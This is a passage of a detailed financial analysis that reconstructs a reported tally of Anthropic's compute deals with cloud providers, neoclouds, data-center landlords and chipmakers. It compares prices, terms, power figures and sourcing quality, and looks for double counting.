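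Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) reported that Anthropic would buy up to 1 gigawatt of Azure capacity and a similar amount of additional compute, which would total 2 gigawatts. This higher total probably arose because the announcement uses "up to one gigawatt" twice, once for Azure capacity and once for Anthropic's initial commitment to Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. Both systems combine GPUs with Nvidia's own general-purpose processors, and Vera Rubin is the newer one.

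Azure will run Claude on Nvidia hardware, so the two passages most likely refer to the same gigawatt, one describing it as Azure capacity and the other as Nvidia hardware. The wording also allows Anthropic to count Nvidia systems rented from other cloud companies toward its commitment to Nvidia, and it later rented such systems on a large scale. Even on that reading, the announcement is poor evidence for a second gigawatt at Microsoft.

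Rijo classes Nvidia as an indirect supplier, which sells GPUs to the cloud companies that Anthropic pays. Nvidia doesn't rent capacity to Anthropic under this deal, but it agreed to work with Anthropic to make Claude run more efficiently on Nvidia's chips and to adapt future chips to Anthropic's needs. Anthropic already had a similar arrangement with Amazon, and in the same announcement it confirmed that Amazon would remain its primary cloud provider and training partner.

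Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. The companies announced no milestones or dates for either investment. The combined maximum of $15 billion is half of what Anthropic promised to spend with Microsoft. Nvidia made the larger commitment, but it will receive its share of Anthropic's spending only when Microsoft or another cloud company buys its systems.

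Sean reports from the amended prospectus that Anthropic has since raised its minimum commitment to Microsoft to $44.9 billion, and that the contract period starts only in November 2026. The increase of almost $15 billion suggests that Anthropic has taken up some of the additional capacity, though the old and new minimums may not cover exactly the same services.

### Why a spending commitment is not an order for chips

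Anthropic promised Amazon that it would spend $100 billion on "AWS technologies" (AWS is Amazon's cloud business), but the companies announced no quantity of any chip. A chip order would specify a model, a quantity and usually a delivery date. Under this agreement, Anthropic can spend the money on Trainium2 now, on Trainium4 later, or on Graviton processors, which do no AI training.

Even if Anthropic spent every dollar on Trainium, the number of chips would depend on the rental price and how long Anthropic rented them. If a chip cost $10,000 a year to rent, a billion dollars would pay for 100,000 chips for one year or 20,000 chips for five. Neither company has published the real prices, which could also change over ten years as new generations of chips come out.

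The minimum commitment is also set in dollars, at $110 billion through April 2036, according to the prospectus. If Anthropic spends less, it pays Amazon the difference, with some exceptions. For example, if Anthropic had used only $90 billion of services by then, it would owe roughly another $20 billion.

Anthropic would almost certainly have to spend far more than the $100 billion minimum to use 5 gigawatts of Trainium for most of the decade. Spread over ten years, the minimum is $10 billion a year, or $2 billion a year per gigawatt if all 5 gigawatts ran throughout. The figure will be higher because the capacity will arrive gradually, but $2 billion is about what 22V Research estimated for a powered building with no servers in it.

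Anthropic can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. With Microsoft, it can also cancel individual blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. That right could matter soon, since Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

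## What did SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda and the smaller cloud companies agree to rent out?

SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda agreed to rent at least 1.1 gigawatts of Nvidia servers to Anthropic for about $125 billion. SpaceX and Nscale account for $45 billion each, and Lambda for $35 billion. Volta Infra, CoreWeave and Akamai agreed to smaller deals worth perhaps $19 billion together. All six deals are for cloud service, with the servers ready to use.

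Most of these deals have weaker support than the ones with Amazon and Microsoft. By 6 September, when The Information published its tally, only SpaceX and CoreWeave had publicly named Anthropic as their customer. Anonymous sources linked Anthropic to the other four. The deals stood as follows on that date:

| Supplier | First public | Price and term | Power | Who named Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
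| SpaceX | 6 May 2026 | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, about $45 billion in total | Over 300 MW at Colossus 1, plus an unknown amount at Colossus 2 | Anthropic and SpaceX |
| Nscale | Late August 2026 | $45 billion over six years | About 460 MW | Anonymous sources |
| Lambda | End of August 2026 | About $35 billion over six years | About 350 MW | Anonymous sources |
| Volta Infra | Early August 2026 | $10 billion over six years | 133 MW | Anonymous sources |
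| CoreWeave | 10 April 2026 | Several years; $6.8 billion in one weak report | No public figure | CoreWeave |
| Akamai | 7 May 2026 | $1.8 billion over seven years | No public figure | Anonymous sources |

### SpaceX: one price for two data centers

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic needed servers that already worked. Its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, published on 6 May, describes an agreement to use all the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which would provide more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. Anthropic was sure enough of the delivery that, the same day, it doubled how much paying subscribers could use Claude Code in a five-hour window and raised the limits for developers who build on its Opus models.

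Musk wrote on X that Colossus 1 was available because SpaceX's AI business, xAI, had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. He had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier in the year, but wrote that he was happy to lease the data center to Anthropic after spending time with its team.

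Anthropic gave no price in May. SpaceX disclosed it on 20 May because it was preparing to sell shares and had to tell investors about its large contracts. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower payments in May and June 2026 while the capacity was still arriving. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure to Business Insider, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. This is the best-documented price of the six because both companies are on record.

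At $1.25 billion a month, the 36 months from June 2026 through May 2029 would come to $45 billion. The exact total is probably a little different, because the full rate only starts in July 2026. That leaves 35 full payments, or $43.75 billion, plus reduced fees for May and June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at "nearly $45 billion", which would make those two fees a bit under $1.25 billion together. That is consistent with the $1.6 billion of second-quarter revenue that SpaceX (2026) reported from all its new cloud contracts. So $45 billion is right to within about a billion dollars, provided the contract runs to the end.

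The price also covers part of Colossus 2, although Anthropic mentioned only Colossus 1 on 6 May. SpaceX describes agreements with Anthropic for capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II" in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the revised share-sale document it filed on 1 June. SpaceX gives one monthly price for all of this capacity and puts the number of GPUs at about 325,000.

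That is roughly 105,000 more GPUs than Anthropic announced for Colossus 1. The extra GPUs are presumably the Nvidia Grace Blackwell (GB200) systems that Tom Brown, Anthropic's compute chief, said the company would add at Colossus 2 during June.

SpaceX did not disclose how much power Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 draws. Colossus 1 averages about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, and at that rate another 105,000 GPUs would need around 140 megawatts. The real figure is probably higher, because many of the chips in Colossus 1 are older and draw less power. Anthropic was therefore renting something like 450 megawatts from SpaceX, and counting the deal at 300 megawatts leaves out about a third of it. In that filing, SpaceX put the compute capacity of the two data centers at about 1 gigawatt, so it had rented nearly half of it to a competitor.

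Anthropic also "expressed interest" in working with SpaceX on several gigawatts of data centers in orbit. It gave no price or date, so those gigawatts don't belong in a count of signed deals.

### The right to cancel on 90 days' notice

After an initial three-month period, either side can end the SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice. SpaceX did not mention the initial period in the first version of its filing, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted, but added it in the June version. SpaceX may have changed the contract in between, but more likely it just described the same contract more fully.

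If the three months started when Anthropic got access in May, they ended in August, so by the date of the tally either company could give notice and end the contract by early December. That left Anthropic committed to only about three more months of rent, or $3.75 billion, of a contract that the reporters counted at up to $45 billion.

SpaceX's accounts also show that less than a third of the contract's $45 billion is firm. In the second quarter, the company reported $14.1 billion of "contracted sales" from several cloud agreements, which excludes any future period that it or the customer can cancel. Anthropic's share must be less than that total, because six months at the full rate, enough to cover the initial period and the notice period, comes to only $7.5 billion.

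Anthropic could use the cancellation right to drop the SpaceX servers once its cheaper capacity from Google and Amazon arrives. The right is also a risk to Anthropic, because SpaceX could withdraw more than 300,000 GPUs with three months' notice. SpaceX, which trains models that compete with Claude, told investors that it can take the capacity back for its own projects if it needs to.

Doing that would be expensive for SpaceX, though. At the full rate, Anthropic pays $3.75 billion a quarter, while SpaceX's entire AI business, including advertising on X, had revenue of $2.6 billion in the second quarter and lost $1.3 billion. Neither side seems to have been looking for a way out, since they later enlarged the deal to $84.5 billion and then to $120.5 billion.

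### Nscale: $45 billion for a building in West Virginia

Nscale, a neocloud based in London, has a contract worth $45 billion, the same as SpaceX's. According to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026), Anthropic agreed to spend that sum over six years for about 460 megawatts at the Monarch campus in West Virginia, in a deal that Bloomberg first reported on 26 August. Nscale will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

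Anthropic will wait more than a year for these servers. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* says the first chips are due in late 2027, in the first of three buildings. ITPro's *Reports*, which relays CNBC's sources, says both the site and Anthropic's access are due at the end of 2027. If the six-year term starts then, Anthropic will be paying Nscale until late 2033, four years after the SpaceX contract ends.

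Aker, a Norwegian investment company that owns part of Nscale, confirmed an Nscale contract of about $45 billion in a regulatory announcement. The announcement did not name the customer, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. Reuters named Anthropic, citing one person familiar with the matter. An Nscale spokesperson told ITPro that the company could not confirm the details, and Anthropic had not replied.

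Even so, the customer is very likely Anthropic. Bloomberg, Reuters, CNBC and the news site Semafor all named it. Some of them may have spoken to the same people, so their reports can't be counted as four independent confirmations. But Nscale and Anthropic could have denied the story, and there is no sign that either did.

In March 2026, Nscale (2026) announced a letter of intent to provide Microsoft with up to 1.35 gigawatts at Monarch. Schulz, in *Mason County Data Center Reportedly Nets Muli-Billion Dollar Client*, writes that this was all the capacity Nscale then planned there and that the deal reportedly fell through over the summer. That left the building available for Anthropic, which took about a third of the space.

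It isn't clear which side ended the plan, and Microsoft may still have had some interest in the site. Capelouto (2026), in *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal*, cites one source as saying that both companies had talked to Nscale about renting the capacity that went to Anthropic. Anthropic was therefore competing for data center space with two of its largest compute suppliers.

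The Microsoft episode is also a reason to be careful with the letters of intent that ServerNews mentions alongside Anthropic's signed deals. Nscale named the customer, the chips and the amount of power in its March announcement, but the plan fell through within about five months.

### Lambda: four companies behind one contract

Lambda is an American neocloud, and Nvidia is one of its investors. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of August that Anthropic would pay Lambda $35 billion for about 350 megawatts in Nueces County, Texas. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic’s $35B Lambda Deal Connects Nvidia to Hut 8*, which summarises the Journal's report, gives the term as six years. Four companies are involved:

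1. Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that has moved into AI data centers, builds the site.
2. Nvidia leases the building from Hut 8.
3. Lambda buys chips from Nvidia and installs them there.
4. Anthropic rents the finished servers from Lambda.

Hut 8 has signed two leases at this campus, called Beacon Point. The May lease is worth at least $9.8 billion over 15 years, and Hut 8 described the tenant only as a "high-investment-grade company" (Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center*, 2026). The July lease has the same price and length and covers 352 megawatts of power for computing equipment, according to W.Media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda*. The investment site SentiSense identifies Nvidia as the tenant in both leases and says Lambda will use one of them for Anthropic (*Anthropic signs $35 B Nvidia‑backed Lambda cloud deal*).

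Hut 8's 352 megawatts and Lambda's 350 are almost certainly the same power, so a tally should count them once. Anthropic's bill should include only the $35 billion, because Nvidia owes Hut 8 the $9.8 billion. Nvidia presumably recovers some of that from Lambda, which charges Anthropic.

Nvidia has promised to pay for the building for 15 years, while Anthropic has promised to use the servers for six. If Anthropic doesn't renew, Nvidia has to find another use for the space for the remaining nine years or so. Anthropic would carry that risk itself if it had leased the building directly.

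The press reports gave no start date for Anthropic's servers. When Hut 8 announced the May lease, it expected power at Beacon Point in early 2027 and the first data hall in the third quarter of that year, according to Particle.news' *Hut 8 Signs $9.8 Billion, 15-Year AI Data Center Lease in Texas*. If that schedule is right, the servers can't start before the second half of 2027. They could start later, because Lambda may be using the campus's second-phase building, which was leased in July.

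No company involved had confirmed the Lambda deal when the news broke. The Standard's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia backed Lambda source says*, a Reuters story, attributes the price and the power to one anonymous source. Reuters asked all four companies for comment outside business hours and got no immediate reply. Hut 8 has confirmed that it is developing the site, but this does not show who will use the servers. For Nscale, a shareholder confirmed that a $45 billion contract exists. Lambda's $35 billion had no such confirmation, so it is the least certain of the three large prices in this group.

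Lambda and Nscale were both reportedly preparing to go public when these stories appeared. A large contract with Anthropic makes a company much easier to sell to investors, so people close to them had a reason to talk to reporters. That is a reason to want the numbers confirmed in a filing, though it isn't evidence that they are wrong. W.Media reports that Lambda was aiming for a valuation of $12 billion, about a third of what Anthropic had reportedly agreed to pay it.

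### Volta, CoreWeave and Akamai

The Information's reporters may not have counted the three smaller deals, since only ServerNews lists them. Together they come to less than 4% of the $517 billion, so including them would hardly affect the dollar total.

Volta Infra, the youngest of the three companies, has the largest deal. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta*, Anthropic will pay the startup $10 billion over six years for capacity in Tydal, Norway, where the bitcoin miner Bitdeer runs a data center on hydropower. Volta said the capacity was 133 megawatts and planned to deliver it in two phases through March 2027. If it keeps to that schedule, Anthropic will have the Vera Rubin servers in Norway several months before the ones in Texas and West Virginia.

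Volta confirmed a $10 billion deal but called the customer only an "AI Lab", according to WowTale's *Volta Announces $10B AI Infrastructure Deal, Reportedly With Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's sources identified the customer as Anthropic. The Paypers' *Anthropic signs USD 10 billion computing deal with Volta Infra* adds that Volta's chief executive would not name the client and that Anthropic and Bitdeer declined to comment.

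The Norwegian site fits Anthropic's stated plans. In its May announcement, Anthropic said some of its expansion would be outside the United States because customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need computing in their own region.

Volta was about seven months old when it signed. Park reports in *Anthropic Locks In $10B European Compute Bet With a Seven-Month-Old Startup* that Volta had raised $300 million at a valuation of $2.4 billion, so the contract is worth about four times as much as the company. Park also reports that a $1.3 billion standby letter of credit from J.P. Morgan backs the agreement. Such a letter is a bank's promise to pay a set amount if its client fails to meet an obligation. The letter would cover only 13% of the contract's value, but its amount is more than four times what Volta had raised from investors.

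CoreWeave (2026) announced on 10 April that it had signed a multi-year agreement with Anthropic, and that the first compute would come online later in 2026. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, called it a "multibillion-dollar contract" in a television interview the same day. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026), he said it would include several generations of Nvidia chips in American data centers, and the companies declined to give precise financial terms.

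The price of $6.8 billion comes from *CoreWeave Signs $6.8B Deal to Power Anthropic's Claude*, a short item on the website of Enterprise DNA, a data training company. The item credits CNBC and describes the deal as one for Vera Rubin chips, which doesn't match Intrator's account of a mix of chips. The figure is plausible for a "multibillion-dollar" contract but too poorly sourced to rely on. If the true price were half or double that, the tally would change by about 1% at most.

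Akamai is best known for speeding up and protecting websites, and renting out compute is still a small part of its business. In its first-quarter results on 7 May, Akamai (2026) announced that a "leading" American developer of frontier (most advanced) models had committed to spend $1.8 billion on its cloud services over seven years. The next day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Inks $1.8 Billion Computing Deal With Akamai* (2026) identified the developer as Anthropic, citing people familiar with the matter. Anthropic declined to comment, and Akamai would not add to what it had disclosed.

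Akamai published the price and term in its own results, so only the customer's name depends on anonymous sources. Spread evenly, the price is about $257 million a year, which is less than Anthropic would pay SpaceX for a week at the full rate. Akamai would receive about $64 million a quarter, or two-thirds of the $95 million that its whole cloud infrastructure business earned in the first quarter of 2026.

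## What do the separate leases of buildings and purchases of chips add?

The separate leases, from Fluidstack, TeraWulf and Riot Platforms, add about 2 gigawatts of buildings with power, and a deal with AMD adds up to 2 gigawatts of chips. Together they add less than 4 gigawatts of computing, because chips need a building to run in, and much of the leased space is for Google TPUs that Anthropic had already ordered. The announced prices of the leases total about $78 billion, and AMD announced no price for its deal.

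| Supplier | Announced | What Anthropic gets | Power | Price and term | First delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluidstack | 12 November 2025 | Buildings, probably with chips included in the price | None announced; 1.43 GW at five known sites | $50 billion, no term given | During 2026 |
| TeraWulf | 6 July 2026 | A building in Kentucky | About 401 MW | About $19 billion over 20 years | Second half of 2027 |
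| AMD | 22 July 2026 | Chips | Up to 2 GW | None announced | First half of 2027 |
| Riot Platforms | 10 August 2026 | A building in Texas | 191 MW | $9.1 billion over 20 years | December 2027 |

### Why Anthropic secures the building first

Anthropic's prospectus describes a newer alternative to cloud service called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power, then build and run the data center, while Anthropic leases the chips separately. Global Data Center Hub quotes the aim as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). The first data center of this kind opened in 2026, and the prospectus names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services.

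Anthropic starts with the building because good sites are scarce. Epoch AI points out that a usable site needs a large power connection and permits, which an empty plot of land lacks. Bitcoin miners already have large power connections, which explains why so many of Anthropic's landlords come from that business. Anthropic also admits in the prospectus that it has underestimated its compute needs.

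At 22V Research's estimated prices, a powered building costs about an eighth as much per year as the same capacity with Nvidia servers installed. Anthropic can therefore reserve a site for 2028 and put off most of the spending until it knows which chips are best and how much demand it has. 22V Research also expects Anthropic to keep more of its revenue as profit by renting buildings directly, and notes that OpenAI is doing something similar.

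Global Data Center Hub argues that a building leased today can take whichever chips are available when it is finished. This is probably too optimistic, since engineers design cooling and power distribution for particular racks. There was hardly any choice of chips at the Fluidstack sites. Google guaranteed leases and debt there to get its own TPUs installed, after talks with the neoclouds CoreWeave and Crusoe about hosting TPUs had largely failed, according to The Information.

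Anthropic also has a competitive reason to lease buildings and buy chips separately. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI products that compete with Claude, and Forlini reports Anthropic's warning that they could put their own compute needs first or learn about its business from its orders. Leasing its own buildings reduces these risks, but Anthropic still depends on Google for chips and on Google's guarantees to make some of its landlords' loans affordable.

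In exchange, Anthropic takes on obligations that outlast the chips. Its 20-year power and data center agreements include rent that rises each year and payments due whether or not it uses the capacity. Some planned sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas, and Anthropic will cover the fuel cost with no cap. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data center provider's power contract. If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic could order fewer chips but would still owe these sums.

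### Fluidstack: does the $50 billion include chips?

Anthropic (2025) announced a "$50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure" on 12 November 2025, with data centers in Texas and New York and more sites to follow. Fluidstack would build the data centers to Anthropic's design and start opening them in 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) noted that this was the first large build-out Anthropic had taken on directly rather than through a cloud partner.

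Neither Fluidstack (2025) nor Anthropic gave a power figure for the project. Both mentioned "rapid delivery of gigawatts of power", but as a reason for choosing Fluidstack.

They also didn't explain what the $50 billion would buy. The loans that followed suggest that it covers chips as well as buildings. Epoch AI found $15.2 billion of debt for buildings at five Fluidstack sites and $34.5 billion for the leasing vehicle's TPUs, which will go into them, for a total of $49.7 billion. "Computing infrastructure" could easily include chips, although Bloomberg wrote that Anthropic planned to spend the money on building data centers, which sounds like construction alone.

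The close match may be partly luck, because Anthropic announced its figure seven months before the TPU loan and the loans exclude the developers' own money. But $50 billion seems too much for construction alone at the known sites. Lenders provided about $10.6 million per megawatt for the five buildings, and at that rate $50 billion would pay for 4.7 gigawatts, more than three times the capacity Epoch AI found. Even if construction cost 50% more than the loans, $50 billion would pay for more than 3 gigawatts. So the $50 billion most likely covers both the buildings and their first set of chips.

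Futurum Group's *Anthropic’s Gigawatt-Scale TPU Deal with Broadcom Creates a Structural Advantage* goes further and treats the April 2026 TPU agreement as part of the same $50 billion. The whole agreement can't fit within that sum, because Broadcom's 3.5 gigawatts alone would cost more than $120 billion at roughly $35 billion per gigawatt.

"Investment" is also a misleading word, because other companies borrow the money for the buildings and chips, and Anthropic pays rent. Anthropic spent just $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. The $50 billion is therefore probably an estimate of the cost of building and equipping the project, while the TeraWulf and Riot prices are rent over 20 years. Anthropic's total rent for the Fluidstack project could be quite different from $50 billion, because the rent has to cover interest and the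 landlords' profit and depends on how long Anthropic stays.

Epoch AI lists these five sites:

| Site | Developer | Power for computing equipment | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Joint venture with Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |

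At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's project companies borrow the money and own the buildings. Fluidstack rents each building when it is ready, on a ten-year lease that it can extend twice by five years. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for operating the building. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. Despite Google's support, the debt carries 7.75% interest, so investors evidently saw risks such as construction delays.

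### TeraWulf and Riot: rent for 20 years

Anthropic also rents from TeraWulf in Hawesville, Kentucky, without Fluidstack in between. Quartz (2026) reported that they signed the 20-year lease on 6 July 2026 and that TeraWulf expects about $19 billion of contracted revenue from the initial term. The campus is on the site of a former aluminum smelter, and Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test* describes how TeraWulf reuses the electrical equipment already there.

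The power and term are well documented. According to Cape Fear Advisors, TeraWulf's July filing lists roughly 401 megawatts, a 20-year term and delivery across 2027 and 2028. Techzine's *TeraWulf signs AI mega-deal with Anthropic* gives a more exact schedule, with the first phase due in the second half of 2027 and the whole campus running by early 2028.

Riot's lease is about half the size. Riot announced on 10 August that a "leading frontier AI lab" had leased 191 megawatts at its campus in Rockdale, Texas. Bloomberg's sources then identified the tenant as Anthropic, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Signs $9.1 Billion, 20-Year Compute Deal With Riot Platforms* (2026). The $9.1 billion price is better supported than the tenant's name, because Riot's law firm also gives it in Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease*. The lease ends in June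 2048, according to the firm, and has two five-year extension options that would bring the total to $16.1 billion.

Techstrong.it reports that Riot plans to deliver 96 megawatts in December 2027 and the rest later. Counting back 20 years from June 2048 gives June 2028, so Riot probably expects to finish around then.

The price of the Riot deal is too low for a purchase of computing, though some headlines make it sound like one, such as The Next Web's *Anthropic signs a $9.1bn, 20-year cloud deal with bitcoin miner Riot Platforms*. At the rate that 22V Research estimated for Nvidia servers, 191 megawatts would cost about $3 billion a year, so $9.1 billion would cover only about three of the 20 years.

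Both leases work out to almost the same rent, $2.4 million per megawatt a year, which makes the two totals more credible. That rent is a little above the $2 million that 22V Research estimated for a powered building, probably because of annual rent increases. Riot's two extensions would add $7 billion over ten years, or $3.7 million per megawatt a year. A rent that started at about $1.8 million and rose 3% a year would produce both of Riot's totals. This calculation ignores the phased delivery, and the contract may set the rent differently.

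Neither price includes chips, which will probably cost Anthropic more than the buildings. At the price the leasing vehicle pays for TPUs, filling the Kentucky campus once would cost about $14 billion. If Anthropic replaced the chips every five years, the length of its chip leases, it would need four sets during the 20-year building lease. Those would cost $56 billion at today's prices, compared with $19 billion of rent. A tally that includes the lease but no chips for the site therefore omits most of the cost of using it.

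### Agreements that are not yet leases

Anthropic has more than a dozen preliminary agreements for American data centers, the letters of intent that ServerNews mentions. *Anthropic turns to Google to back massive data center push*, which credits The Information and Reuters, puts their combined capacity at more than 1 gigawatt. Anthropic was discussing whether Google could guarantee the rent, as Google does at the Fluidstack sites.

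These letters aren't binding contracts, so they don't belong in a total of signed deals. Some of them may also have turned into the leases described above. The TeraWulf and Riot leases account for 592 megawatts. If either began as one of the letters, including both the letter and the lease would count the same building twice.

On the day Riot announced its lease, Anthropic set up a platform called Theseus Infrastructure with the Australian investment firm Macquarie and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves. Macquarie (2026) says its funds and GIC will own the platform, which will build data centers and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements. The partners still had to identify sites, so Theseus was a plan for future leases. ServerNews doesn't include it among Anthropic's deals.

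### AMD: up to 2 gigawatts of chips

The AMD deal covers chips but not a building to house them. AMD announced on 22 July 2026 that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of its MI450 series GPUs. The GPUs come in Helios racks, which AMD sells as complete units with its own processors and networking equipment. Anthropic already used an earlier AMD chip, the MI355X, but AMD did not say on what scale.

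Deployment of the first gigawatt should begin in the first half of 2027, when the first racks are due. AMD did not say when the full gigawatt would be running, and it gave no date for the second gigawatt.

The only dollar figure in the announcement is $5 billion, the most that AMD has committed to invest in Anthropic. Because that money would go to Anthropic, it is not the price of the chips and does not belong in a list of Anthropic's compute costs. It would also be far too low as a price, since the leasing vehicle is paying about seven times as much for a little over 1 gigawatt of TPUs.

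AMD wrote that Anthropic would "deploy" the chips but did not say who would own them. Anthropic could buy them, or lease them from a company set up for the purpose, as it does with TPUs. AMD also agreed to work with Anthropic on software, using Claude to make AI programs run faster on AMD chips. The software will affect how useful the 2 gigawatts are, because developers have written much more AI software for Nvidia's GPUs than for AMD's.

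AMD did not name a data center either. The Kentucky and Rockdale buildings open in the second half of 2027, too late for the first racks if AMD keeps to its schedule. Together they could hold only about 0.6 gigawatts, so Anthropic needs other space for most of the AMD chips, in buildings it leases or at a cloud company.

### How a building and its chips get counted twice

Adding the capacity of the Fluidstack buildings to that of their TPUs would count the same computing capacity twice. The five buildings can power 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment, and the leasing vehicle is buying a little over 1 gigawatt of TPUs that will run on that power. Anthropic therefore gets a little over 1 gigawatt of computing from these contracts, and could get at most 1.43 gigawatts if it filled every building. Listing the buildings and chips as separate entries would give a total of about 2.4 gigawatts.

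A total in dollars should normally include both rents, but the $50 billion for Fluidstack is probably an exception. If that sum already covers the TPUs, adding their cost from another deal counts them twice in dollars as well as in gigawatts.

The same chips may also appear in the tally under Google. SemiAnalysis wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic had committed to more than a million TPUs, with about 400,000 bought directly and 600,000 rented through Google's cloud. The chips bought directly are probably for the Fluidstack sites. At roughly 1 kilowatt each, they would draw about 0.4 gigawatts. The overlap could be larger, because the leasing vehicle has since ordered more than twice that much.

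Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI data centers, lists Anthropic's Texas and New York project with Fluidstack separately from the TeraWulf and Cipher sites, but warns that they could be the same places. Epoch AI's list shows that they overlap, since it includes TeraWulf's Lake Mariner and Cipher's Barber Lake in the Fluidstack project.

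## How do the deals add up to the two totals?

The announced prices and power figures can add up to $517 billion and 14.8 gigawatts only if the reporters left out some deals or counted some at less than the announced amount. The Information's itemised list is behind a paywall, so outsiders have to infer which deals it includes and at what amounts. Several combinations fit the published totals about equally well, so a match is only weak evidence that the reporters counted the deals that way.

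### All the deals in one table

By 6 September 2026, the public record contained 14 agreements that could belong in the tally:

| Supplier | Chips | Power | Price | Term | First delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2025 | Up to 1 million TPUs | Well over 1 GW | "Tens of billions of dollars" | None given | 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom, April 2026 | Next-generation TPUs | 5 GW | About $200 billion | 5 years | 2027 |
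| Amazon | Trainium2 to Trainium4 | Up to 5 GW | More than $100 billion | 10 years | First half of 2026 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Up to 1 GW | $30 billion | None given | None given |
| Fluidstack | Probably TPUs, with buildings | None given | $50 billion | None given | 2026 |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs, including GB200 | Over 0.3 GW | About $45 billion | 3 years | May 2026 |
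| Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 0.46 GW | $45 billion | 6 years | Late 2027 |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | 0.35 GW | $35 billion | 6 years | Probably second half of 2027 or later |
| TeraWulf | None, building only | 0.401 GW | $19 billion | 20 years | Second half of 2027 |
| Volta Infra | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 0.133 GW | $10 billion | 6 years | By March 2027 |
| Riot Platforms | None, building only | 0.191 GW | $9.1 billion | 20 years | December 2027 |
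| CoreWeave | Several Nvidia generations | None given | None confirmed | Several years | Later in 2026 |
| Akamai | None given | None given | $1.8 billion | 7 years | None given |
| AMD | MI450 GPUs | Up to 2 GW | None given | None given | First half of 2027 |

Only nine of the 14 deals have both a definite price and a power figure. The AMD deal can add 2 gigawatts to the power total but nothing to the dollar total. The Fluidstack deal adds $50 billion but no gigawatts, unless the reporters had a power figure that Anthropic never published. The two totals in the headline therefore cover different sets of deals, even if the reporters worked from one list.

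### The dollars: $505 billion, and a gap of $12 billion

Seven deals account for $505 billion of the $517 billion: Google ($200 billion), Amazon ($100 billion), Fluidstack ($50 billion), SpaceX and Nscale ($45 billion each), Lambda ($35 billion) and Microsoft ($30 billion). That leaves $12 billion for the smaller deals. The summaries of the original article give the same prices, though they combine Amazon with Google and Lambda with Nscale, so this part of the reconstruction is fairly secure.

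| Smaller deals added to the $505 billion | Total |
|---|---|
| Volta | $515.0 billion |
| Riot and Akamai | $515.9 billion |
| Volta and Akamai | $516.8 billion |
| TeraWulf | $524.0 billion |
| TeraWulf and Riot | $533.1 billion |
| Volta, Akamai, TeraWulf and Riot | $544.9 billion |
| The same four, plus CoreWeave at $6.8 billion | $551.7 billion |

Volta and Akamai together fill the gap almost exactly. Five smaller deals have reported prices, including a poorly sourced one for CoreWeave, and of the 32 possible combinations of these deals, only Volta plus Akamai gives a total that rounds to $517 billion. The match could still be a coincidence, because the 32 sums all lie between zero and $47 billion, so there was roughly an even chance that at least one would fall within half a billion dollars of the gap.

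The TeraWulf and Riot deals are the only two for a building with no chips, so a reporter counting computing capacity could reasonably leave them out and still include Volta and Akamai.

The evidence about the article's contents suggests that the count includes the two building leases. Both of the fuller summaries mention TeraWulf, and The Information tagged its article with TeraWulf and Riot but not with Volta or Akamai. The Wallstreetcn summary also says the reporters counted data center leases. But including the two leases at full price brings the total to $533 billion, which is $16 billion more than the reported $517 billion.

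The Information's reporters may have counted only part of the 20 years of rent. Most of the $517 billion is due over roughly ten years. If they stopped counting in September 2036, ten years after the article, the two buildings would have been open for about eight and a half years. With the rent spread evenly, Anthropic would have paid $1.4 billion a year for both, or about $12 billion in total. That would fill the gap as well as the Volta and Akamai deals do, though no one has reported that the reporters counted this way.

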